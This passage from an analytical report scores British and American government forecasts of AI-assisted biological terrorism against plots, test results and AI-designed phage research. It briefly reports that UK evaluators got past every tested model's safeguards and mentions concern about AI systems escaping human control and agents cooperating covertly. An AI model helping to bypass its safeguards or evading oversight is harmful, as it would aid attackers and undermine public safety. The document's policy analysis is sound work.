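In other cases, AI helped with writing and planning. According to The Daily Wire's *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*, a 17-year-old detained in Singapore in 2024 had used a chatbot to write his pledge of allegiance to Islamic State and a manifesto. The same article describes a French teenager who repeatedly used ChatGPT while allegedly preparing attacks in 2025. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* mentions further cases in Canada, Israel and Finland, and reports that extremist groups had until then used AI mainly for propaganda.

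### The ricin plot

One documented plot from this period involved ricin, a toxin from castor seeds. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men and accused them of planning to poison people with it. Investigators linked the men to Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. An official told ThePrint (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*) that the doctor had gathered equipment and raw materials and started making the toxin, but had not finished. The official said the method "seemed to be perfect", though forensic scientists were still testing the product's purity.

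The evidence that AI played any part is weak. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. The report is a demonstration of software that Indago sells for drafting intelligence reports. The software wrote it from Indian press articles, and people changed only the formatting. ThePrint's account of the investigation does not mention AI. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) treats the case as an early example of AI in a toxin plot, but it takes the chatbot detail from Indago, so it is not a second source.

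Even by Indago's account, the detailed instructions for making ricin came from the doctor's handler abroad. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* (2025) also reported that the men acted on directions from Pakistan, and that pistols and ammunition had arrived by drone. When India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026, it accused them of working under foreign handlers, according to News On AIR (2026). If ChatGPT contributed anything, it helped the doctor find supplies, beyond what a search engine gave him.

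The unfinished ricin plot in 2025 would not have been unusual before chatbots existed. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, or a little under one a year. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made crude, very impure preparations.

### Was there a rise?

Broekaert and Webber (2025) keep a database of attacks and plots in which people used AI for planning. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, they report a notable rise in 2025. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects from operational security to explosives, to create images of a planned attack, and to get step-by-step advice in conversation.

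The rise is probably real, but it is weak evidence that AI made attackers more capable. Chatbots became everyday tools over the same period, so more attackers would have used them even if the chatbots didn't help. Police have also learned to look for chat histories, and a mention of ChatGPT makes a case more newsworthy. But some uses never come to light. Alexe points out that people can run open models on their own computers, where a company cannot see what they ask.

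Other researchers found slower change. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) described relatively slow adoption, with groups mostly using AI to improve things they already did. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a 2026 report by Juelich found that AI may currently help terrorists only with attack planning and troubleshooting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the expected effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

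### Scoring the judgments

The table covers the annex's judgments that bear on biological threats, directly or through a broader claim. It omits the judgment that physical risks will "likely" rise, because the UK government was referring to AI built into infrastructure. Only the first eight of the 13 judgments use a yardstick term.

| Judgment | Probability word | What would make it true | Verdict at the end of 2025 |
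| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical supply chains remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | Attackers with AI still need materials or equipment that are hard to get | Right |
| AI keeps lowering barriers for less sophisticated actors | Almost certain | Unskilled people find attacks easier than they did before | Undecidable for biology |
| AI enables such actors to carry out attacks previously beyond them | Almost certain | Someone completes an attack that would have failed without AI | Undecidable for physical attacks |
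| Groups, activists and lone actors use AI for ideological, political or personal ends | Likely | Documented cases | Right |
| AI speeds up some related technologies, including biotechnology | Realistic possibility | An advance in one of these fields comes sooner because of AI | It happened, so the forecast was narrowly on the wrong side of 50% |
| The resulting increases in risk come after 2025 | Likely | The added danger appears at some later date | Undecidable, with no end date |
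| AI multiplies the force of security risks | Almost certain | Unclear | Too vague |
| Unanticipated threats emerge | Almost certain | Any threat that the government had not thought of | Too vague |
| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | None ("more likely") | Attackers mostly use known methods | Right for the physical plots on record |
| AI could enhance terrorists' weapons development and planning | None ("has the potential") | Almost anything | Too vague |
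| AI can assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks | None ("can") | A model does so in a test | Right, but already true in 2023 |
| Other barriers to such weapons persist | None ("will") | Components, equipment and tacit knowledge stay hard to acquire | Right |
| AI speeds up the fall of those barriers | None ("could") | Almost anything | Too vague |

Only three of the eight judgments with a yardstick term had an outcome clear enough for a Brier score, where lower is better. Taking the middle of each band, "almost certain" becomes 0.975, "likely" 0.65 and "realistic possibility" 0.45. The three scores are:

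- Supply chains remain an impediment: (0.975 − 1)² = 0.0006
- Groups and lone actors use AI: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12
- AI speeds up some related technologies: (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30

The average is 0.14, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The supply-chain judgment is right because AI did not let anyone avoid the need for physical materials. The experts whom Alexe quotes in 2026 still thought a viable biological agent required controlled materials, specialised knowledge and repeated practice. But the plots of 2025 are a poor test of the judgment. A car bomb is not a "sophisticated" attack in the way a biological weapon would be, and the doctor in Hyderabad already had his raw materials. Police arrested him before it became clear whether skill would have been the harder barrier.

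The judgment on biotechnology scores worst, although many readers would call it a success. In everyday English, "realistic possibility" suggests that nobody should be surprised if the event happens, but on the yardstick it means a 40–50% chance. The event did happen. By September 2025, for instance, researchers had used AI to design complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the genomes worked. Even if the event hadn't happened, a forecast of 45% could have scored no better than 0.20.

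The likelihood was also low for such a broad forecast. The UK government predicted faster development in "some" of several fields, including quantum computing, new materials, telecommunications and biotechnology, so faster development in one or two would have been enough. According to the discussion paper, AI tools were already designing simple proteins when the annex came out. The drafters may have wanted proof that a whole field had sped up, which is much harder to establish. They didn't specify, so a stricter scorer could reasonably call the judgment undecidable.

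The average is fragile for another reason. It leaves out the two "almost certain" judgments about less sophisticated actors, because nobody can tell from the public cases whether AI made the difference. If both were true, the average over five judgments would be

(0.0006 + 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.0006 + 0.0006) / 5 ≈ 0.09.

If both were false, each would score 0.975², or 0.95, and the average would be

(0.0006 + 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 5 ≈ 0.47.

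The first result is excellent, and the second is much worse than guessing 50% every time. Choosing between them requires knowing what the attackers could have done without a chatbot. Trials that compare volunteers with and without AI can help show this, but the first ones came after the annex.

The judgment about lower barriers is not limited to physical attacks, and it is easier to defend if cyber attacks and fraud count. But even if AI does help amateur fraudsters, that would not be evidence that it helps amateur biologists.

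### Why the absence of an attack proves little

Nobody has publicly documented an AI-assisted biological attack that took place before the end of 2025. This does not confirm the annex, which contains no forecast of such an attack. Even if it did, a single outcome would reveal very little about whether the forecast was well calibrated, because calibration is measured across many forecasts. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time.

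Suppose the UK had called an AI-assisted biological attack over some period "highly unlikely", and another government had called it a "remote chance". The midpoints of those bands are 15% and 2.5%. If no attack occurred, the UK would score 0.0225 and the other government 0.000625, which looks 36 times better.

But both governments expected no attack. The first gave that outcome an 85% chance and the second 97.5%, so the outcome barely favours the second. An observer who started out undecided between the two should now think that the second was right with a probability of

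0.975 / (0.975 + 0.85) = 0.53,

or 53%. To reach 95%, the observer would need 22 quiet periods of the same length, or nearly half a century, with the underlying risk unchanged all that time. AI is changing much too fast for that.

The "almost certain" judgments have the same difficulty. An analyst whose "almost certain" predictions come true only 80% of the time is badly overconfident, but any one of them will still probably be right, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that the analyst is well calibrated. Ten predictions could be better evidence, but three of the annex's ten are the same prediction about unanticipated dangers, and several others depend on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

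### Sound caution or safe wording?

There is a good case that the annex was sensibly cautious. It came out during a week of dramatic warnings, but said that a person with a chatbot would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. It ranked digital dangers as the most likely to materialise by 2025 and forecast that AI would mostly amplify known threats. The physical plots of 2025 fit that forecast. People made bombs and tried to make ricin, as others had for decades, and used a chatbot for part of the research.

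Leaving "weapon instruction" without a probability was also defensible. No studies had compared chatbots with web search, so there was almost no evidence on which to base one.

The annex can be criticised because its most confident claims could hardly have turned out false. It judged that supply chains would remain "an impediment" but did not indicate how large. That judgment is right if an attacker gives up for lack of materials, and also if the attacker gets them after some trouble, as the Palm Springs bomber allegedly did through an accomplice. It would be wrong only if materials became no trouble to obtain, perhaps because companies would do every physical step for anyone who asked. The discussion paper's mention of cloud labs shows that this was imaginable in 2023, but hardly anyone expected it within two years.

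Similar wording makes other judgments hard to prove wrong. The UK judged it "highly likely" that governments would lack *full* insight into what private companies were doing, which would be true of almost any industry. It also judged that some unanticipated threats would emerge, but it did not list the threats it had anticipated, so any surprising threat would count as confirmation.

The UK judged in 2023 that open-source models were "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025, which shows that it could make testable forecasts. The claim had a clear subject and a comparison that outsiders could make, and a single strong release could have proved it wrong. It turned out to be right, and it deserves more credit than the supply-chain judgment even though its score, 0.0225, is worse.

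So the annex's picture of physical attacks was broadly accurate, but its record gives little reason to trust the next forecast from the same drafters. They took few risks on this subject, and the Brier score rewards a safe claim as generously as a difficult one. Britain's own standards for analysts now ask for judgments that evidence could prove false. A forecast on biology that met them might have been:

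> It is highly unlikely that, by the end of 2025, a court or government will publicly find that a person without scientific or medical training has made a usable biological agent or toxin with a chatbot's help.

On the public record, this would also have been right. The ricin case would not have counted against it, because the main suspect was a doctor and had not finished the process. But the word "help" could still cause a dispute. If an untrained man had completed the process from his handler's instructions and had asked ChatGPT only where to buy something, scorers would have had to decide whether that counted as help.

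## How have later UK assessments treated the threat?

Even on the most generous reading, the annex's deadlines passed at the end of 2025. Since the annex, British officials have discussed AI and biology in two documents from July 2025, a set of test results from December 2025 and an October 2026 speech by the head of MI5, the domestic security service. The officials sound more worried than the annex did, but they make fewer claims that anyone could check. None of the four sources gives a probability for an AI-assisted biological attack.

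### The two documents of July 2025

The Chronic Risks Analysis leaves out probabilities on purpose. The UK government describes it as "not about predicting the future" and argues that traditional probabilistic methods work less well for systemic, long-lasting risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science instead reviewed the literature on each risk, used workshops or existing government scenarios to imagine how it might develop, and mapped which other risks it was most likely to interact with.

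The analysis has no separate entry for an AI-assisted biological attack, which falls across three entries: changes in terrorism, the impacts of AI, and the expansion of engineering biology. The officials also show organisations how to build scenarios from several risks at once, with an example that combines AI-designed ransomware and a shortage of people to defend against it. They advise users to keep the most challenging scenario and not to limit themselves to what seems likely, so a scenario built this way is not evidence that anyone thinks it probable.

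The argument against giving probabilities is only partly convincing. "The expansion of engineering biology" is a trend, not an event, so it makes little sense to ask how probable it is. But the UK government also makes a claim about probability when it states that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely. Officials could have estimated the size of that increase, at least as a rough range. They plan a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, but because the current one gives no estimate, readers will only be able to compare the descriptions.

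The other July document, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025), does make a claim about likelihood. It states that the biosecurity risks facing the country "are more likely, diverse and intersect in new ways out to 2030". This is hard to act on because it gives no starting probability. A rise from 1% to 2% would call for a different response from a rise from 20% to 40%, though both are a doubling. The strategy also covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so the statement could be true if bird flu made a pandemic more likely while the threat from terrorists stayed the same.

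The officials were more guarded about AI itself. They wrote that AI-enabled scientific tools and engineering biology offer large benefits for drugs and vaccines but "have the potential to introduce new risks of misuse". This claim is as hard to prove wrong as the 2023 statements that used "could".

The progress report gives more detail about who makes the judgments. By mid-2025 the UK Government had set up a permanent team to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. It had also created an "all source" threat assessment for chemical, biological and radiological security, which combines secret and open material, to guide policy across departments. Officials add that they cannot disclose some of the work for national security reasons. The internal assessment may well contain up-to-date judgments with proper probability words, but the public cannot see them.

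### What the AI Security Institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does the evaluation work and published its first public overview of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on two years of tests, concentrates on large language models released between 2022 and October 2025, and consists almost entirely of capability judgments.

The simplest tests are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Experts with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The models scored below these experts in 2022 but overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% above them.

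That last figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%. The best model, at 60% above that, scored about 61%, so it still lost roughly four marks in ten. The 2022 models, at 40% below the experts, would have scored about 23%. The improvement is large, but "60% better than experts with PhDs" makes the best model's score sound higher than it was. The experts scored low partly because AISI made the questions hard.

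AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, for several dual-use procedures, and AI graders marked each one out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would fail. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. An AI grader might reward text that only looks complete, so AISI checked a selection of the protocols in a real laboratory and found they were feasible. A model can write such a protocol in seconds, adapted to the reader's level of knowledge, while a human expert needs several hours.

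AISI also tested people without a scientific background. One group used leading models to write a protocol for a virology task, and the other used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group using models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If a fraction *p* of a group succeeds, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose that 10% of the internet group had succeeded, a figure chosen only for illustration. Their odds would be 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.52, and converting back gives

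0.52 / (1 + 0.52) = 0.34,

so 34% of the AI group would have succeeded, about three and a half times as many. The ends of the confidence interval would correspond to 24% and 47%. If only 1% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean fewer than 5% in the AI group. The ratio is good evidence that the models helped, but it does not reveal how many people ended up with a workable plan.

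The result also reflects how well volunteers could write a protocol rather than whether they could carry it out, and AISI notes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow as well as to produce. Models could already produce feasible protocols unaided, so some volunteers may have done little more than pass on what the model wrote. Advice on fixing failed experiments is more relevant to carrying out a protocol, and AISI scored the advice of today's models as up to 90% better than that of human experts, which is again a relative figure. AISI has separately studied how using a model affects people's success at real laboratory tasks, and said it aimed to publish more of those results.

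The models' clearest weakness was in designing plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. The designer has to identify the right DNA sequences, retrieve them from databases, and join them in the right order in a text file. AISI gave models web search and biology software. In the easier version of the test, it also supplied the database keys for the sequences. In the harder version, models had to work out which sequences they needed and where to find them. Models had learned to do even the harder retrieval but still struggled to complete a whole design, for instance because they put the sequences in the wrong order.

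AISI nevertheless wrote that AI might cut plasmid design from weeks to days. Both findings can be true, because a trained biologist can save a lot of searching by using the retrieved sequences and correcting the faulty order, while a novice may not notice the error. On this task, the 2025 models therefore probably gave more practical help to people who already had the skill. Models released since then may not have this weakness, since the newest models in the report are now more than a year old and AISI described rapid progress on every kind of task it tested.

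A would-be attacker also has to get the model to answer. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took much more effort than others. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts had to do 40 times as much work to get past one model's safeguards as they did for another model released six months earlier. AISI also cites outside data showing that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. So a company's safeguards delay access to a capability for only a limited time.

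AISI says its report "should not be read as a forecast" because the tests do not capture everything that determines real-world impact. It also warns that the report may underestimate what models can do at their best. Its strongest claim about misuse is that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". The evidence supports this for knowledge and planning but reveals little about materials or whether anyone wants to attack. Outsiders cannot fully check how closely the tasks resemble dangerous work, since AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse.

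### MI5's speech of October 2026

MI5 deals with intentions. Its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, gave his annual public account of threats to the UK on 13 October 2026. He said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, paraphrased him more broadly, as worried about AI's potential to change the stakes on existing or new bioweapons. That wording could cover states as well as terrorists.

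CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported McCallum's view that AI has the potential to help make destructive bioweapons but that nobody has yet realised that potential. McCallum has access to secret intelligence, so his statement adds something to the public record, which could miss a foiled plot. But the absence of an attack so far is weak evidence about the chance of one next year.

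People rank their concerns by some mixture of how probable an event is and how bad it would be, so "greatest concern" isn't a likelihood judgment either. In an invented example, an arson attack with a 90% chance of happening that would kill five people has an expected death toll of 4.5, while a biological attack with a 0.1% chance that would kill 100,000 has an expected death toll of 100. A security chief could reasonably worry far more about the biological attack while thinking it 900 times less likely. The UK's 2023 view that digital dangers were the most likely to materialise is therefore compatible with McCallum's ranking.

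McCallum did use a standard probability phrase in the speech, saying that an attack is "highly likely", but he was referring to terrorism of every kind, not specifically to AI-enabled biological attacks. The phrase comes from the national threat level. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), a police page, gives the level as "severe", the second highest of five, and defines it with that phrase. Most of the terrorist use of AI that MI5 has seen is more ordinary than bioweapons work. McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

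CNN quotes him as saying that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI. Constantin recounts that Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern, because AI amplifies expertise that people already have. She also listed know-how, materials, equipment and delivery as large remaining barriers. AISI's results give both views some support. The protocol study found a clear benefit for people without scientific training, while the plasmid tests suggest that a user still needed skill to complete the work. Settling the question would require evidence on whether untrained people with AI can complete difficult laboratory work, and not only plan it.

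McCallum's emphasis may have shifted over the year. In his October 2025 speech he called it "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, in a passage about systems escaping human control, according to iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025). In 2026 he raised that danger again, alongside people's misuse of AI. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, has since told a conference in Doha that MI6 was working to identify potential chemical and biological risks, among others, The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026) reported on 5 December. In that report she, too, described work on a risk without saying how likely it was.

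### How the wording has changed since 2023

The table sets the annex's wording beside the closest later statement on the same subject.

| Subject | 2023 annex | Later statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less skilled attackers | AI will "almost certainly" keep lowering barriers for them | They "may" gain capability if guardrails fail (McCallum, quoted by CNN, 2026) |
| Barriers to biological and similar weapons | Falling, and AI "could" speed this up | Some barriers to risky research "are eroding" (AISI, 2025) |
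| Scientific knowledge | AI "can" assemble it | The best models beat experts on test questions (AISI, 2025) |
| Terrorists' use of AI | AI "has the potential" to improve planning and weapons | MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use it (McCallum, 2026) |
| Probability of a biological event | None given | Biosecurity risks of all kinds "more likely" to 2030 (UK Government, 2025) |

On capability, officials now report measurements instead of possibilities. In 2023 no study had compared people using a chatbot with those using web search. By 2025 AISI had made that comparison for at least one task. The change in the second row follows from that work and looks justified.

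The wording about less skilled attackers has become weaker, although the evidence has become stronger. The change probably doesn't reflect a loss of confidence. McCallum was speaking in public, where officials don't apply the yardstick to every sentence, and he added a condition about guardrails. The annex's claim also covered cyber attacks and fraud. Still, the wording alone makes the government seem less sure than before, even though its tone is more confident.

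None of these statements replaces the annex's scaled likelihood judgments. The National Risk Register gives a likelihood for CBRN attacks, but that likelihood covers attacks by any means, with or without AI. Of the UK documents discussed here, the annex is still the most explicit about AI-enabled risk, though the period it covered has ended.

One reason for the caution is the lack of cases. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said it had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Analysts can look for trends in that many cyber incidents, but for AI-assisted biological attacks they have test results, a few plots that mostly involved explosives, and whatever secret intelligence exists about people's intentions.

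In the October speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin reports that he wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government a single version of the truth, so that departments do not offer competing views. The centre would combine AISI's knowledge of what models can do with MI5's knowledge of who might use them, both of which a likelihood judgment needs. But a single agreed view can hide disagreement from ministers unless the centre states its confidence and explains where its experts differ.

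The centre is MI5's third of this kind, after units for terrorism and for state threats. The terrorism unit sets the national threat level, which is public, and the centre could publish its judgments in the same way. A similar level for AI-enabled biological attacks would show the public whether official concern was rising or falling, but it would be a poor forecast. ProtectUK defines "severe" as meaning that an attack is highly likely, and "critical" as meaning that one is highly likely in the near future. The four levels below "critical" have no timeframe, so no period without an attack, however long, could prove them wrong.

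## What did the US assessments ordered in 2023 conclude?

Four days after Rishi Sunak announced the UK's annex, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.4 covered AI and CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and led to two studies. The Department of Homeland Security had six months to report to the President, and the National Academies published their study in March 2025. Neither body published a numerical estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack. But the National Academies committee made some claims about technology that were specific enough to be proven wrong, and within six months a laboratory result contradicted the plain reading of one of them.

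### What Biden asked for

According to the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate "the potential for AI to be misused" to develop or produce CBRN threats, and to consider how AI could counter them. The department's report had to assess which types of AI model might present these risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee those models. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to hire the National Academies for the second study, which had no fixed due date. Biden wanted that study to explain how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, and whether it was dangerous to train models on the government's own pathogen data.

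Biden did not ask either body how likely an attack was. He asked about "potential", which mostly refers to capability, so officials could answer in full without estimating what any terrorist would do. It would be a bit unfair to criticise them for leaving out a probability.

Before either study had begun, Biden used the same section to order better screening of synthetic DNA purchases, on the ground that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse.

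President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as defunct. Homeland Security had reported before the revocation, and the National Academies finished their study despite it. The order's continuing duties lapsed, including Homeland Security's duty to send White House officials a yearly report on how DNA screening performed in stress tests.

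### The Homeland Security report

For the first report, staff of the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office consulted experts from across the department and from the Department of Energy, private AI labs, universities and outside organisations that test models, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024).

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) focused on chemical and biological threats. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) recounts the department's finding that publicly available AI tools could lower the barrier for malicious people seeking information about such weapons. Access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, but DHS warned that cloud labs might let someone do part of the physical work remotely and perhaps anonymously. The UK's discussion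 paper had raised the same possibility six months earlier.

The officials also saw weaknesses among those responsible for preventing misuse. AI companies handled safety differently and had "inconsistent access" to experts on chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The US also had no overall legal framework for overseeing AI research. Most of the recommendations follow from these gaps. The office wanted criteria for keeping the most sensitive biological data out of public databases, standards for which chatbot answers are unacceptably dangerous, and customer checks for high-risk tools and services.

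The report's wording on likelihood is weak. In one passage that Nextgov quotes, the officials wrote that more capable and more widespread AI tools "may lead to significant changes" in the threats facing the US over time, including by "influencing the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack". This sentence gives no date or direction, since AI could influence the likelihood of an attack by reducing it. Because of the "or", a change in means alone would also make it true. The claim would therefore be hard to disprove, even over the next fifty years.

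A second passage does give a direction for the likelihood: gaps in existing security rules, combined with more use of AI, "could increase the likelihood of both intentional and unintentional dangerous research outcomes". But this covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and it attributes the possible increase as much to the gaps in the rules as to AI. A third passage, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), states that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland".

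None of these passages uses a term from the US intelligence scale, on which "likely" means 55–80%, so readers can't use the scale to translate them into probability ranges. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office didn't have to use the scale, because the directive that contains it binds intelligence agencies and the office isn't one.

Mary Ellen Callahan, the head of the office, was less guarded in person, saying in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors". The UK had judged in 2023 that AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers. Within a year, officials had made nearly the same claim as a 95–100% probability, as something that "could" happen, and as a plain fact. The evidence did not change enough in that time to explain the differences,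 which probably come from the type of document and how many people had to approve it.

A spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would build AI into its existing threat and risk assessments for federal, state and local partners. If the department has since made a proper estimate of likelihood, that estimate is more likely to be in one of those assessments than in a public document.

### What biological tools could design

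The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) focuses on biological AI tools, so its findings are more relevant to skilled groups than to a novice with a chatbot. The committee behind it had 12 members, from universities, biotechnology firms, Microsoft and government laboratories.

The committee set out to measure what it called ∆AI, the uplift that comes from AI alone. If a competent laboratory can already alter a toxin by conventional methods, an AI tool's ability to do the same is not in itself a reason for alarm.

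To find where the uplift occurs, the committee used a standard description of biological engineering as a cycle in which scientists come up with an idea, design, build, test and learn from the results. The committee found that AI helps most with the idea and the design, and gives some help with learning from the data, but does not necessarily make building and testing easier.

Suppose a project requires 10 weeks of design and 40 weeks of building and testing. If AI cuts the design time to one week, the project takes 41 weeks instead of 50, a reduction of only 18%. If the AI's designs are also good enough to halve the rounds of building and testing, the total falls to 21 weeks. The committee wrote that future tools that reduce the need for testing in this way, or automated laboratories that speed it up, would be a significant development.

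The committee then judged three design tasks separately, from the simplest to the most complex.

| Design task | What the committee found in March 2025 | Scale of possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple biomolecules, such as toxins | Existing tools can design and redesign them | Probably local |
| Changing a known pathogen to make it more virulent | Tools may be able to model a few specific features, but data are lacking and the biology is very complex | Up to an epidemic or pandemic |
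| Designing a new virus | No existing tool can do it, and no known dataset could train one | Up to an epidemic or pandemic; the most serious uplift if it came |

Assessing each task separately is much more useful than giving a single verdict on "AI and bioweapons", because readers can see which finding would have to change before the worst outcomes became more plausible. In 2025, the tools were best at the simplest task, designing toxins, which also had the least potential for harm. The committee still saw a risk there, warning that AI-designed toxins may get past DNA companies' screening.

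All three findings are judgments about capability. The closest thing to a probability is the statement that the threat from toxins "likely would be limited to the local level". That statement is about severity, and the committee's summary does not tie "likely" to a percentage. The committee acknowledged this and referred readers to a 2018 National Academies framework for a full risk assessment, which also covers how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the attacker would need, and how well defenders could respond.

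### Triggers for looking again

The committee knew that its findings would go out of date, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. Officials would agree in advance on which developments should trigger a new assessment, without having to predict when those developments would happen.

Some of the triggers concern data, because AI models need data to learn from. If scientists find clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and the severity of the disease they cause, officials should check whether AI models can now predict or design virulence. If good data connecting virus sequences to the spread of outbreaks become available, officials should look for new models of transmissibility. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories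 had worked out over decades. Someone watching that database grow might have foreseen AlphaFold, so the committee called biological data the leading indicator of new AI capabilities.

Other triggers concern the models themselves. One is the development of models that "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can copy itself. The committee wrote that if such models are developed, officials should assess the risk of bioweapon development.

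### The viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, announced that it had used AI to design complete genomes of bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The team started from a well-studied phage, used models trained on large collections of genomes, and made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, which yielded 16 novel viruses. *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, also gives this number and mentions press coverage of AI-designed viruses in August 2026.

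The committee had written that no available tool "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo". Six months later, a team had designed 16 phages, which are viruses, and this appears to directly contradict the committee's statement.

The committee can reasonably be defended on two grounds. "De novo" can mean "from scratch", and the team started from a known phage. The committee was also asked about epidemic-scale threats, and its summary links virus design to predicting how an agent causes disease and spreads, so in that context the sentence is about viruses dangerous to people. But the committee did not write that, and an official who read only the sentence would have been surprised by the team's work in September.

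| Finding of the committee | Effect of the phage work |
| --- | --- |
| No available tool can design a virus de novo | Overturned if "virus" includes phages and "de novo" allows a known starting point; otherwise it stands |
| No known dataset could train such a tool | Overturned for phages on the same reading; not for viruses that infect people |
| Tools cannot accurately predict disease and transmissibility | Not tested, because the team worked with bacteria |
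| Designs still need laboratory testing | Supported, since roughly 19 designs in 20 failed |
| AI does not necessarily remove the barriers to physical production | Not tested, because the team had expert staff and a well-equipped laboratory |

The last three rows matter more for the likelihood of an attack than the first two. A phage only has to work in a bacterium that scientists can grow overnight, so the team could quickly find out which designs worked. Whether a virus spreads between people and makes them ill depends on much more than whether it can copy itself, and the committee's point about missing data applies to spread and illness. The models' developers had also excluded from the training data viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The phage work is therefore not evidence that AI could design a human pathogen, although it does make it unsafe to assume that no tool can design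 any virus.

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, still made the point about laboratory work in late 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* states that someone has to physically make and evaluate an AI-generated design to find out whether it has any practical value.

The committee's finding about data has held up worst. The committee expected new datasets to give early warning of new capabilities, but the phage work seems to have needed no special new dataset, because the team adapted models that its members and their collaborators had already trained on existing genomes. This is one case, and new datasets may still give early warning for human viruses, where data are scarce. But it suggests that officials also need to watch what people do with existing models.

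Even a well-informed expert panel can publish a judgment that soon goes out of date. Brian Hie, a leading researcher whose laboratory did the phage work, was a consultant to the National Academies committee and wrote its background paper on AI models, according to the report's front matter. The committee's "no tool can" statement still held for only half a year.

Did the result set off the committee's trigger? The phages were novel and could copy themselves. Whether the models could generate them "predictably" depends on what the word means. Any single design had about a 5% chance of working, which few people would call predictable. But if the designs were independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in a batch of 50 would be

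1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92,

or 92%. The committee gave no success rate and did not say whether phages count. Its summary also names nobody to decide that a trigger has been met. The sensible reading is that the phage work should have led to a fresh assessment, which is all the trigger calls for, and that such an assessment might well have concluded that the danger to people had hardly changed.

### The annual threat assessments

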